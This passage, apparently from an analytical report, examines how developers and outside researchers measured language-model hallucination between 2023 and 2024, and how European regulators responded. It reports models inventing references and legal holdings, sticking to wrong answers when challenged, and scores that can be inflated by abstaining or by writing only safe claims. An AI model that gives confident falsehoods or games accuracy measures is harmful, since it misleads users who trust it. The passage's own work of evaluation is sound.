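The reward model learns from each pair to score the rewritten answer higher. No person has to read the answers, but the method can only remove errors that GPT-4 detects. If GPT-4 misses an invented headcount in a summary, the reward model can learn to give a higher score to an answer that still contains it.

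The same blind spot may have affected the 29-point gain, because OpenAI trained the model to satisfy a checker based on GPT-4 and then used GPT-4 as one of its graders. The human evaluations could have caught what the automatic ones missed, but OpenAI published a single figure and didn't say which method had produced it. The open-domain test had a similar weakness. Its questions and the training data both came from flagged real-world answers, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had kept the two apart.

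It's also unclear how much this training achieved. The system card compares an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version on many risks, such as advice on violence, but for the two hallucination gains it compares the launch version only with GPT-3.5. Those gains therefore combine the effects of a better pretrained model and the hallucination training.

### TruthfulQA and calibration

OpenAI published something closer to a before-and-after result on TruthfulQA, the public test of common misconceptions. It reported accuracy of around 60% with its measures against hallucination, compared with 30% for an unidentified "earlier version". After pretraining alone, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after training on human feedback. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation that models pick up these myths from web text.

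In the report's two example questions, GPT-4 correctly chose the statement that you can teach an old dog new tricks, but it chose Presley instead of Perkins as the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions appeared in the data for the human-feedback stage, so some of the 60% could be memorised answers.

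OpenAI also tested GPT-4's calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. Using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, OpenAI grouped the options A to D by the probability GPT-4 gave them and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. OpenAI described the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" but wrote that the later training "hurts calibration significantly".

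This was one of the most informative results in either document. Kalai and colleagues later argued that pretrained models are close to calibrated, and OpenAI had already shown this for its best model. GPT-4's probabilities therefore gave a usable warning of error before the final training and a weaker one afterwards. But the test covered only the probability of a letter in a multiple-choice exam. A chatbot's user sees words rather than probabilities, and a model can write "certainly" before an answer to which it gave a low probability.

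### The risk of greater trust

OpenAI warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who get good answers on familiar subjects start to trust the model on unfamiliar ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users check 80% of its answers, catching every error in those they check. Unnoticed errors then make up 4% of all answers. If a new model is wrong only 10% of the time, but its users trust it more and check only 40% of its answers, that share rises to 6%. OpenAI published no figures on how often users checked answers.

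The company added that GPT-4 could stick to incorrect information when challenged, and that its authoritative tone and accurate detail made its mistakes more convincing than those of earlier models. Hedging was not a reliable remedy, because some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that a cautious tone might lead users to trust the model more, and users might stop noticing the caveats over time. OpenAI recommended that companies building on GPT-4 document its limits and tell their users to evaluate its output critically, but it had not told those companies how large the risk was.

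### What OpenAI withheld

Outsiders could not learn the questions in the factuality tests, the number of questions in each category, or the tasks in the closed-domain test. They also did not know how graders treated a partly correct answer or an "I don't know", so they could not tell how many failures were wrong answers and how many were abstentions.

The GPT-4 report also gave no error rate for ordinary use, although OpenAI had the material to estimate one. It had taken 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or its developer API, and collected one response to each from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Labellers, who did not know which model had written each response, preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of prompts. A footnote explains where the prompts came from, what OpenAI filtered out and what it asked the labellers. If OpenAI had also asked them to mark false statements, it would have had a rough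 error rate for everyday prompts, with the method documented.

For lack of better data, researchers relied on the nine-category chart. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), a paper on climate change and sustainability, reproduces the chart and calls it "prudent and sensible" to presume similar performance in that field, although none of the nine categories matches it. That inference is generous, because adversarial tests can be much harder than the questions a policy analyst would ask, or simply different from them.

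OpenAI also withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In the system card, OpenAI described one safety concern, a race in which developers would lower their standards to keep up. Forecasters it had recruited predicted that launching later and with less publicity would slow such a race. OpenAI planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

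Critics objected that OpenAI was abandoning its founding purpose. Fortune (2023) recalled that Elon Musk, a co-founder, had chosen the name because he wanted a transparent laboratory that published all its research. It also quoted the quip "I think we can call it shut on 'Open' AI". Meta, by contrast, argued when it released Llama 2 that July that openness would give small businesses access to AI systems and let academics, civil society and policymakers examine their risks.

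OpenAI's reasons have some force for architecture and training methods, which a competitor could copy, but they don't cover the missing test details. Knowing how many questions a test had, or what share GPT-4 got wrong, would not help a competitor build a rival model. A developer may have a good reason to keep the questions secret, since a model could train on them once they are public. But OpenAI didn't offer that reason, and it could have published the counts without revealing the questions.

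Secrecy about training data made hallucination harder to measure, because a test shows little if the model has already seen the answers. OpenAI checked and found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, were in GPT-4's training data, so it dropped those results. Nobody without access to the data could have found this. OpenAI's disclosure about training was also uneven. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an item-by-item record of what the company revealed about GPT-4, gives the company no credit for disclosing whether it augmented its data, yet the system card describes step by step how OpenAI made its synthetic closed-domain comparisons.

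### Llama 2 and a misleading match with GPT-4

*Llama 2* (2023) lists "a propensity towards hallucinations" among the chat model's limitations but gives no rate. Meta measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, scoring the model by the share of its generated answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning for chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 33.3% | 57.0% |
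| Llama 2, 13 billion | 41.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 43.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 50.2% | 64.1% |
| ChatGPT | – | 78.5% |

Fine-tuning raised every score, as human feedback had raised GPT-4's, and the second-largest chat model scored higher than the largest. Meta disclosed that its best result was 11 points below ChatGPT's.

The scores in this table are not directly comparable with those in OpenAI's documents, because Meta scored free-text answers and OpenAI scored a multiple-choice version of the benchmark. ChatGPT scored 78% in Meta's test and GPT-4 scored around 60% in OpenAI's, which makes GPT-4 appear less truthful. OpenAI's own chart, however, shows GPT-4 well ahead of GPT-3.5, the model behind the earlier versions of ChatGPT.

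Meta and OpenAI also expressed gains in different units. Meta reported "a 21.37% increase" in truthfulness and informativeness from the smallest Llama 1 to the smallest Llama 2. The score rose from 27.4% to 33.3%, or about six percentage points. OpenAI had given its gains in percentage points, so comparing Meta's 21% with OpenAI's 19 points would mix a relative change with an absolute one.

Meta also measured refusals, counting one as false only if the model turned down a legitimate request because of misplaced safety concerns. It did not count replies that 2024 was beyond the model's knowledge. This makes sense for a safety test, but it left no figure for how often Llama 2 admitted ignorance, the kind of refusal that bears on hallucination. Meta mainly made up for this by releasing the model, which anyone with suitable hardware could run and test.

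### Claude 2.1 and the claimed halving

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023. Time reported the following week that the model seemed comparable to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and, like them, still made things up. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* promised a model card with every future release and offered the Claude 2 card as an example of the company's approach.

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November. *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) reported, under the heading "2x Decrease in Hallucination Rates", that the model made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. The test used difficult factual questions that targeted known weaknesses in current models. Its scoring rubric distinguished wrong answers, such as naming Montero as Bolivia's fifth most populous city, from admissions of uncertainty.

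Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* gives details that the announcement left out, but uses different terms. It limits "hallucinations" to cases where the model treats something unreal as present, such as summarising a document that nobody has attached. It classifies answering questions from memory as "factual accuracy", and includes the Bolivian example and the rubric under that heading. The headline about hallucination rates therefore rested on a test that Anthropic's own appendix did not classify as a test of hallucination. The appendix defines hallucination in the narrower sense and gives an example, but reports no separate result for it.

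The appendix also shows that the "large set" of questions in the announcement was a list of 150. Many were so hard that Anthropic didn't expect a model to answer them correctly without help. A model can halve its false statements on such questions without learning anything. Suppose Claude 2.0 had answered 60 correctly and 60 wrongly, and been unsure about 30. If Claude 2.1 had replaced half of those wrong answers with "I'm not sure", it would have 60 correct, 30 wrong and 60 unsure. That would benefit users, but false statements would still have halved if the model had also become unsure about 20 questions it used to get right.

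Anthropic partly disclosed why Claude 2.1 improved. It said the model was much more likely to decline to answer than to give incorrect information, which suggests that caution accounted for much of the gain. Anthropic also deserves credit for a rubric that separated wrong answers from an honest "I don't know", which no score published by OpenAI or Meta had done. However, the sample was small. If 30 of 150 answers were wrong, the rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about six points either way.

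For questions about long documents, Anthropic reported 30% fewer incorrect answers and a three to four times lower rate of wrongly concluding that a document supported a claim. It described these tests as early-stage. The appendix also charts results on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that comes with passages from Wikipedia. Anthropic tried to remove every question that Claude could answer from memory, so that a correct answer would show that the model had used the passages.

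### Gemini 1.0's three measures

Google came closest to publishing an ordinary error rate. *Gemini* (2023) describes three tests of factuality. In the closed-book test, the model answers without a source, and people check each response. The prompts ranged from simple questions, such as who is prime minister of India, to requests like a 500-word speech in favour of renewable energy. In the attribution test, the model works from supplied material, and annotators check whether that material supports the response. In the hedging test, the prompt has no valid answer, for example because it rests on a false premise, and an automatic system checks whether the model acknowledges this.

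Google compared the finished version of Gemini Pro, its mid-sized model, with a version that had no training aimed at factuality. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | No factuality training | Finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book responses with inaccuracies | 6.7% (5.8–7.8%) | 3.8% (3.1–4.8%) |
| Responses attributable to the source | 40.2% (37.9–42.5%) | 60.0% (57.6–62.1%) |
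| Unanswerable prompts hedged correctly | 0% | 69.3% |

Google described the first change as a halving, but the rates it published fell from 6.7% to 3.8%, a 43% reduction. Readers can also estimate the size of the test from the intervals. For a share p of n independent responses, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p, so the widths in the first row imply roughly 1,900 to 2,400 responses.

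The same model could fairly be called 96% accurate or 60% faithful, depending on the row, because the rows measure different tasks. As with the BBC journalists' summaries, the attribution figure doesn't mean that 40% of those responses were false. The hedging result is more worrying because, even after training, the model failed to hedge correctly on about three in ten prompts that had no valid answer.

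The 3.8% figure also depended on which prompts Google chose, and it did not publish them. In the same paper, an early version of Gemini Pro without search or other tools correctly answered 59.0% of Natural Questions and 39.2% of Realtime QA, another question set. With tools, it scored 68.0% and 70.8%. The model may have declined some of the remaining questions, but these scores make it hard to read 3.8% as the chance that any given answer was wrong. Google didn't report how often the model declined to answer in the closed-book test, and declining would have lowered the inaccuracy rate.

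Google used the word "factuality" in more than one sense in its Gemini paper. It praised its smallest models, Gemini Nano, for "exceptionally strong performance on factuality, i.e. retrieval-related tasks" given their size. The smaller of the two Nano models correctly answered 18.8% of questions in the Natural Questions benchmark from memory, and 38.6% when given retrieved text.

The factuality table omits PaLM 2, Google's previous leading model, along with competitors' models and Gemini Ultra, the largest version. It shows how much one stage of training helped one model, but not whether Gemini was more truthful than PaLM 2. The paper does include PaLM 2 in its comparisons on exams, mathematics and translation, and Google had people check how well PaLM 2 followed complex instructions (it followed 59.5% of them, against 77.8% for the Gemini chatbot running on Pro). By the time of *Gemini 2.5*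 (2025), Google was citing public factuality tests that other developers could also run.

### Whether GPT-4 or Claude 2.1 hallucinated less

In late 2023, a law firm choosing between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 might have asked which was less likely to make things up. GPT-4's headline figure was a 19-point gain in accuracy over GPT-3.5, and Claude 2.1's was half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. The counts in this table are invented but consistent with both figures.

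| Results per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| GPT-4, if it mostly corrected wrong answers | 69 | 6 | 25 |
| GPT-4, if it mostly answered where GPT-3.5 abstained | 69 | 25 | 6 |
| Claude 2.0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Claude 2.1 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

GPT-4 makes less than a third as many false statements as Claude 2.1 in the first case, but more than Claude 2.1 in the second. OpenAI's gain in accuracy is consistent with both cases.

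Both companies also published charts from which a reader could estimate some of the underlying scores, but those scores weren't directly comparable because the models had answered different questions. A model that knows 90% of common facts and 30% of obscure ones would score 78% on a test if four-fifths of the questions were about common facts, and 42% if four-fifths were about obscure ones. Anthropic had chosen many questions that it expected models to fail, and OpenAI had designed its own to be adversarial in a way it did not describe. A lower score on either test could reflect a worse model or a harder test.

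TruthfulQA was the one public benchmark that might have allowed a comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. OpenAI's TruthfulQA chart included an Anthropic model from an earlier research paper, but not Claude 2.1, which did not yet exist.

Ranking the two models would have required asking both the same questions, grading the answers by the same rules, and publishing how many questions each answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. Anthropic's 150 questions would have been enough to detect a large difference, but with error rates of around 30%, a gap of less than about ten points could have been due to chance.

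## How outside researchers built their own tests, 2023 to 2024

Developers' reports rarely let readers compare rival products, but anyone with a subscription or developer access could put the same questions to several models and compare the answers. From 2023, academics and companies did this for biographies, news summaries, reference lists and legal research. Grading long answers by hand was expensive, so many of them used another model to grade the answers, and their results depended on how well that model graded.

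### FActScore and single facts

A paragraph is harder to grade than a quiz answer because it is often partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they graded single facts instead. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Ask the model for a biography of each person, and set aside any reply that declines.
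2. Split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. InstructGPT proposed a split and freelancers corrected it.
3. Have other freelancers check each fact against English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the person.
4. Calculate the supported share of each biography's facts, and average these shares over all the biographies the model wrote.

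A biography y with a set of facts A scores f(y) = (number of facts in A that Wikipedia supports) / |A|. The model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. The table also breaks down the remainder, calculated from the published labels.

| Model | Declined | Supported (FActScore) | Not supported | Irrelevant | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% | 26.3 |
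| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% | 34.7 |
| Perplexity, with web search | 9.3% | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 40.8 |

More than half of the 28.5% of Perplexity's facts that were not rated as supported were irrelevant, often copied from search results, so the figure is not a rate of false claims. Min and colleagues also examined 30 of its "not supported" facts. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence, such as the claim that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023 (it was 2020). Another seven were claims that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, five were subjective, and three were the annotators' own mistakes. Perplexity's citations were about as common in unsupported sentences (37.6%) as in supported ones (36.0%), so they did not indicate which sentences to trust.

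ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned in training text to 16% for the rarest. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models get facts wrong when those facts seldom appear in the training text. The 58.3% therefore depends on the mix of names, and ChatGPT would have scored much higher on a list of heads of state.

Human grading cost about $4 per biography, so the team built an automatic estimator. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether each fact is true or false. In one version, a fact must also pass a second check based on how well its words fit the retrieved text. Min and colleagues reported an error below 2%. This is the gap between the estimated and human scores for a whole model, so wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. Labelling facts at random would have come within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's score and 8.3 points of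 ChatGPT's, because both scores were near 50%.

The small error also depended on choosing the right version for each model. The version that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity. A tester with a new model and no human labels can't know which version to choose. Min and colleagues recommended running both and reporting how well they agree.

The FActScore team used its estimator on 6,500 biographies, 500 each from twelve models and from human writers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable scores, but GPT-4 declined to answer less often and wrote 61 facts per biography to ChatGPT's 37. If 60% of each model's facts were supported, a GPT-4 biography would contain about 37 supported facts and 24 unsupported ones, while a ChatGPT biography would contain about 22 and 15. Both models would have the same FActScore. A model can also raise its score by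 writing only the safest claims, so the team advised testers to publish the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

FActScore could also mark true facts as unsupported because they were missing from the subject's own Wikipedia page. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people check 786 facts from the same biography task using the whole internet. FActScore agreed with the majority of them on only 69.97% of the facts. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but it appears on Wikipedia's page for the film and not on Flaherty's, so FActScore marked it as unsupported. The example shows a real fault, although Zhao and colleagues were promoting their own checker, which agreed with the majority on 89.31%.

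### SAFE and the reward for longer answers

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove both limits in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and built SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks facts using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE uses a language model to split a response into facts and rewrite each so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the question, runs up to five searches on each remaining fact, and decides whether the results support it.

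The team compared SAFE's labels with human labels on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged SAFE to be right in 76 and the humans in 19. They described SAFE's performance as "superhuman". If every shared label was correct, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the humans about 77%. Both figures are upper limits, because some shared labels could be wrong.

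VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The comparison was also unfair because the human labels came from the FActScore project, which told its freelancers to judge facts by Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. Some of the humans' "errors" may therefore have been correct judgments about whether Wikipedia supported a fact. In Zhao and colleagues' test, where the people could also use the web, SAFE agreed with them on 84.48% of facts. That makes it a useful but slow checker, taking nearly 29 minutes and costing about $0.49 per response.

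Wei and colleagues also introduced F1@K, a score that penalises short answers. If a response has |C| claims and S of them are supported, then

- precision P = S / |C|
- recall R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims that the tester thinks a full answer should contain. Here are three hypothetical responses scored with K = 32, which Bang and colleagues later used in *HalluLens*.

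| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10 | 100% | 31% | 48% |
| Medium | 40 | 32 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Long | 64 | 32 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The long response scores higher than the short one, even though it contains 32 unsupported claims and the short one contains none. With K = 10, the short response would score 100% and come first. F1@K combines how informative an answer is with how accurate it is, so it should not be read as a hallucination rate. On the long-answer part of *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues reported almost the same F1@32 for Claude 3 Haiku (58.54%) and Claude 3 Sonnet (58.50%), although 35% of Haiku's claims and 43% of Sonnet's were unsupported.

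Answer length also affects precision. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that the share of supported claims fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To test whether early mistakes were causing later ones, they planted an error in the first sentence, but it barely changed what followed. They attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it can state reliably. Two developers could therefore report different claim-level rates for the same model by asking for answers of different lengths.

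The checkers' definition of an error is a bigger problem. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people judge 320 claims from model responses against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. They were inconclusive for the other 42%, usually because they left part of the claim unaddressed. A checker with only two labels marks all of these "unsupported", so a model that is rarely wrong about anything a search can settle could still score 55%. Song and colleagues also found that SAFE extracted claims not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number", and split one sentence about a museum into several overlapping claims, each of which counted towards the score.

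Checkers also miss errors. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) tested several on 678 claims that people had labelled, and the best reached an F1 of 0.63 at finding the false ones. A checker would get that score if it flagged 63% of the false claims and 63% of the claims it flagged were false. *EAVer* (2026), an attempt to improve on FActScore and SAFE, separately reports how often a checker passes claims it should have rejected, because this error inflates the tested model's score. Despite these weaknesses, checking claims one by one became the usual way to grade long answers, and developers later used it in their own system cards.

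### Vectara's leaderboard for summaries

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools to businesses, avoided the open web by testing only closed-domain hallucination. It began publishing a leaderboard in November 2023, with an announcement titled *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Vectara gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail news stories, and told it to summarise each one using only the passage provided. Some models refused to summarise some of the documents, so Vectara calculated hallucination rates on the 831 that every model had summarised.

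A detector called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, after Simon Hughes, who led its development) then scored each summary from 0 to 1 by comparing it with its document. A summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is the share of hallucinated summaries, and a model that copied out each article would have a rate of 0%. Because this is a response-level rate, a summary with one invented detail counts as much as one with ten.

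By August 2025, the leading models had become hard to tell apart on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. It listed hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, 1.5% for GPT-4o, 1.8% for GPT-4 and 1.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test used 831 documents, so the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo was about four summaries.

The detector's errors could easily exceed that gap. Tamber, Bao and colleagues tested the open version of HHEM on four collections of human-labelled summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper written largely at Vectara. HHEM's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hallucinated and clean summaries, was 65.8%. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o scored 77.4% as a detector. One of the four collections consisted of hard cases on which detectors had disagreed, and leaving it out raises HHEM's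 average to about 70%. Vectara says on its leaderboard page that the rankings use a commercial version of the detector, which may be more accurate.

Tamber and colleagues also compared the leaderboard with human judgments of ten models. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the opposite order from the annotators. The human labels came from the hard cases, so the two rankings would probably match better on ordinary articles. A new method called FaithJudge, which shows the grading model other summaries of the same article with people's corrections, reversed only six pairs. Vectara deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own detector, particularly because it also sells hallucination detection and had entered its own model, which ranked fifth.

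In late 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance. It kept the new set private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the articles but also stops outsiders from checking them. The new prompt forbids inference and limits the summary to a fifth of the article's length. GPT-5 had scored between 1.4% and 4.9% on the old set, depending on its reasoning setting, and scored above 10% on the new one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.6%. Because the test changed, the higher scores don't show that models had become worse.

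Results from *HalluLens*, where models answered from memory, count against Vectara's description of its rate as a good analogue for "how truthful the models are overall". GPT-4o was wrong on 45% of the questions it attempted, thirty times its 1.5% rate on Vectara's old summarisation test. The order of models can also change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher rate than GPT-4o on summaries (3.9%) but a lower one on *HalluLens* (27%), partly because it declined more than half of the questions. A summariser has the facts in front of it and only has to avoid adding to them. A low rate on that task is useful to a company that wants a chatbot to answer from its own manuals, but the test doesn't measure whether the same chatbot knows a birthday or a court decision.

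### Invented references

References are well suited to an audit because a cited article either exists or doesn't. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines. They then searched databases and websites for each of the 636 references in the 84 reviews.

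Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong date or volume number. By these figures, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references were both real and substantially correct, compared with about 62% of GPT-4's.

These results provided what OpenAI's GPT-4 report had lacked, a rate for each model on the same task, with a definition that any librarian could apply. They supported OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 hallucinated less, but also showed that nearly one in five of its references might not exist. The rates apply to ChatGPT answering from memory in 2023. A chatbot that searches a library catalogue first is much less likely to invent a title, although it can still misreport what the article found.

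### Legal questions and products sold as hallucination-free

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mainly at Stanford, tested general-purpose models on randomly chosen US federal cases, using court records to check the answers. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a case existed or which judge wrote the opinion, to ones that required legal understanding, such as whether two cases agreed with each other. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%.

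The team had no ready answer key for questions about a case's central holding, so it asked each question repeatedly and counted contradictions, since two incompatible answers can't both be right. This gives only a lower bound on the hallucination rate, because a model that repeats the same mistake never contradicts itself. The models also tended to accept false premises. When asked why a judge had dissented in a case where that judge had joined the majority, a model would often supply a reason.

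The rates come from models answering from memory about randomly chosen cases, many of them obscure, but lawyers ask more often about well-known ones. Legal publishers argued that their products solved the problem by retrieving real documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* They wrote 202 legal queries and registered their plan before running the test, so that they couldn't adjust the questions or scoring to suit the results. The queries included general research questions, questions about a particular jurisdiction or recent change in the law, simple factual questions, and questions with false premises. People graded every response. A response counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did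 not support its claim. Refusals and answers with no supporting source counted as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the 202 queries and answered 65% accurately. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucination but did not come close to eliminating it. The margins of error are about five points for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw, so the gap between the two products is unlikely to be due to chance.

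Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated on 17% of the queries, the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its responses were incomplete. Of the responses it did complete, more than two-fifths were hallucinated, compared with about one-fifth for Lexis+ AI.

The vendors disputed the study. Its first version, released in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had not given the team access to its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law is a library of practical guidance and was never meant for general research into case law. The objection was reasonable, though the company had caused the problem by refusing access. It then granted access, and the team added the Westlaw tool to a revised version, where it did worse than Ask Practical Law AI.

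Thomson Reuters also said that its internal tests, based on how customers used the tool, showed accuracy of around 90%. That figure and the Stanford result could both be correct, since the Stanford researchers had included questions designed to expose weaknesses. But outsiders could not check the figure because the company did not publish its test questions. LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that its linked citations led to real documents, not that its answers would be perfect. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would probably have expected more, since the company could keep that promise even if an answer misstated the law and linked to a real case that said the opposite.

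Both companies could also change their products at any time. An outsider who reran the 202 queries six months later would be testing different software under the same name. They couldn't tell whether a different result came from better retrieval, a new underlying model or chance. Researchers who use a developer's interface can choose a dated version, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and retest it until the developer withdraws it.

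### Leaked questions and answers that shift with wording

Public test questions, such as those in TruthfulQA and OpenAI's later SimpleQA, can leak into training data and make a test out of date. Bang and colleagues dealt with this by having a model write 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each run. To keep the test stable, they drew equally from ten levels of page prominence. Over three runs, a model's results varied by about one percentage point on average. Automation added some error. The generated "correct" answer was wrong in 2.8% of a checked sample, and the grading model misjudged about 4% of responses.

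They also asked about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", a name made by mixing the names of real species. No training text can contain the answer, so the right response is always to say so. GPT-4o treated the invented things as real 66% of the time when their names were mixtures of this kind, but only 19% of the time when language models had made up the names of businesses, events and products. A single figure for all made-up entities would therefore depend heavily on how the names were invented.

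Most of these tests put each question to the model in one wording. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) showed that this can hide inconsistent answers. They gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in several formats, for example with the options reordered, and measured "ambiguity", the share of questions on which at least two formats produced different answers. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the accuracy of the open model GPT-NeoX-20B varied by less than half a point, at about 29%, but its answers changed on 52% of the questions.

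Accuracy can stay level across formats because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right in each of two formats, but only 15 of those questions are the same. Its accuracy is 30% in both formats, but it is reliably right on only 15 questions. Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern on Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, where accuracies were around 25% to 30% but only 15% to 20% of answers were consistently correct. A single deviation is enough to mark a question as ambiguous, so adding formats can raise the ambiguity figure but cannot lower it.

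The two tests also revealed different kinds of error. Models tended to repeat the same wrong answer in every format on TruthfulQA, as expected from Lin and colleagues' account of learned myths, but they were mostly guessing on Med-HALT. A doctor could expose a guess by rephrasing the question, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently. Ganesh and colleagues found the same limitation in automatic hallucination detectors, which mainly detect inconsistency and miss errors that the model repeats.

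The study used only multiple-choice questions, and many of the models it tested were small or old, so its percentages don't apply to the chatbots that the Stanford team tested. But legal queries and requests for biographies can also be worded in many ways, and researchers who pose each one only once can't tell which errors the model makes consistently.

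## What regulators asked for when figures were missing, 2023 to 2024

Outside researchers could test a chatbot's answers, but regulators could also order a company to hand over its records, change its product or stop handling personal data. In 2023 and 2024, Italian, US federal and Texas authorities used these powers on companies whose products generated false information. OpenAI had withheld most details of its GPT-4 tests and published no error rate for ordinary use, so the Italian and federal authorities had no figure to check when their cases began. In the Texas case, the company had given an error rate, but the state doubted it because it was so low.

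### Italy and the GDPR's accuracy rule

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. According to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it, and that ChatGPT's answers were not always correct. The last objection came under Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

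To apply that rule, the Garante needed to know whether ChatGPT made false statements about people and whether OpenAI could correct them. OpenAI's public documents were little help, because none of the nine categories in its GPT-4 factuality chart covered facts about private individuals. *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later Garante decision in the case, notes that some of ChatGPT's information did not match the facts. The Garante could act on that without an error rate, because even one wrong date of birth is inaccurate personal data.

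According to Mondaq's *The DPA Suspends ChatGPT Service in Italy* (2023), the Garante's second order, on 11 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to make changes. One condition was that people could have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It offered erasure, but told the Garante that it was technically unable to correct inaccuracies for the time being.

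The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, discussed Italy's action in April 2023 and set up a task force on ChatGPT as a result. In May 2024 the task force reported that users were likely to believe ChatGPT's statements about people, whether or not they were accurate. It wanted OpenAI to explain that the output was probabilistic and had limited reliability, but said this warning alone would not satisfy the accuracy rule.

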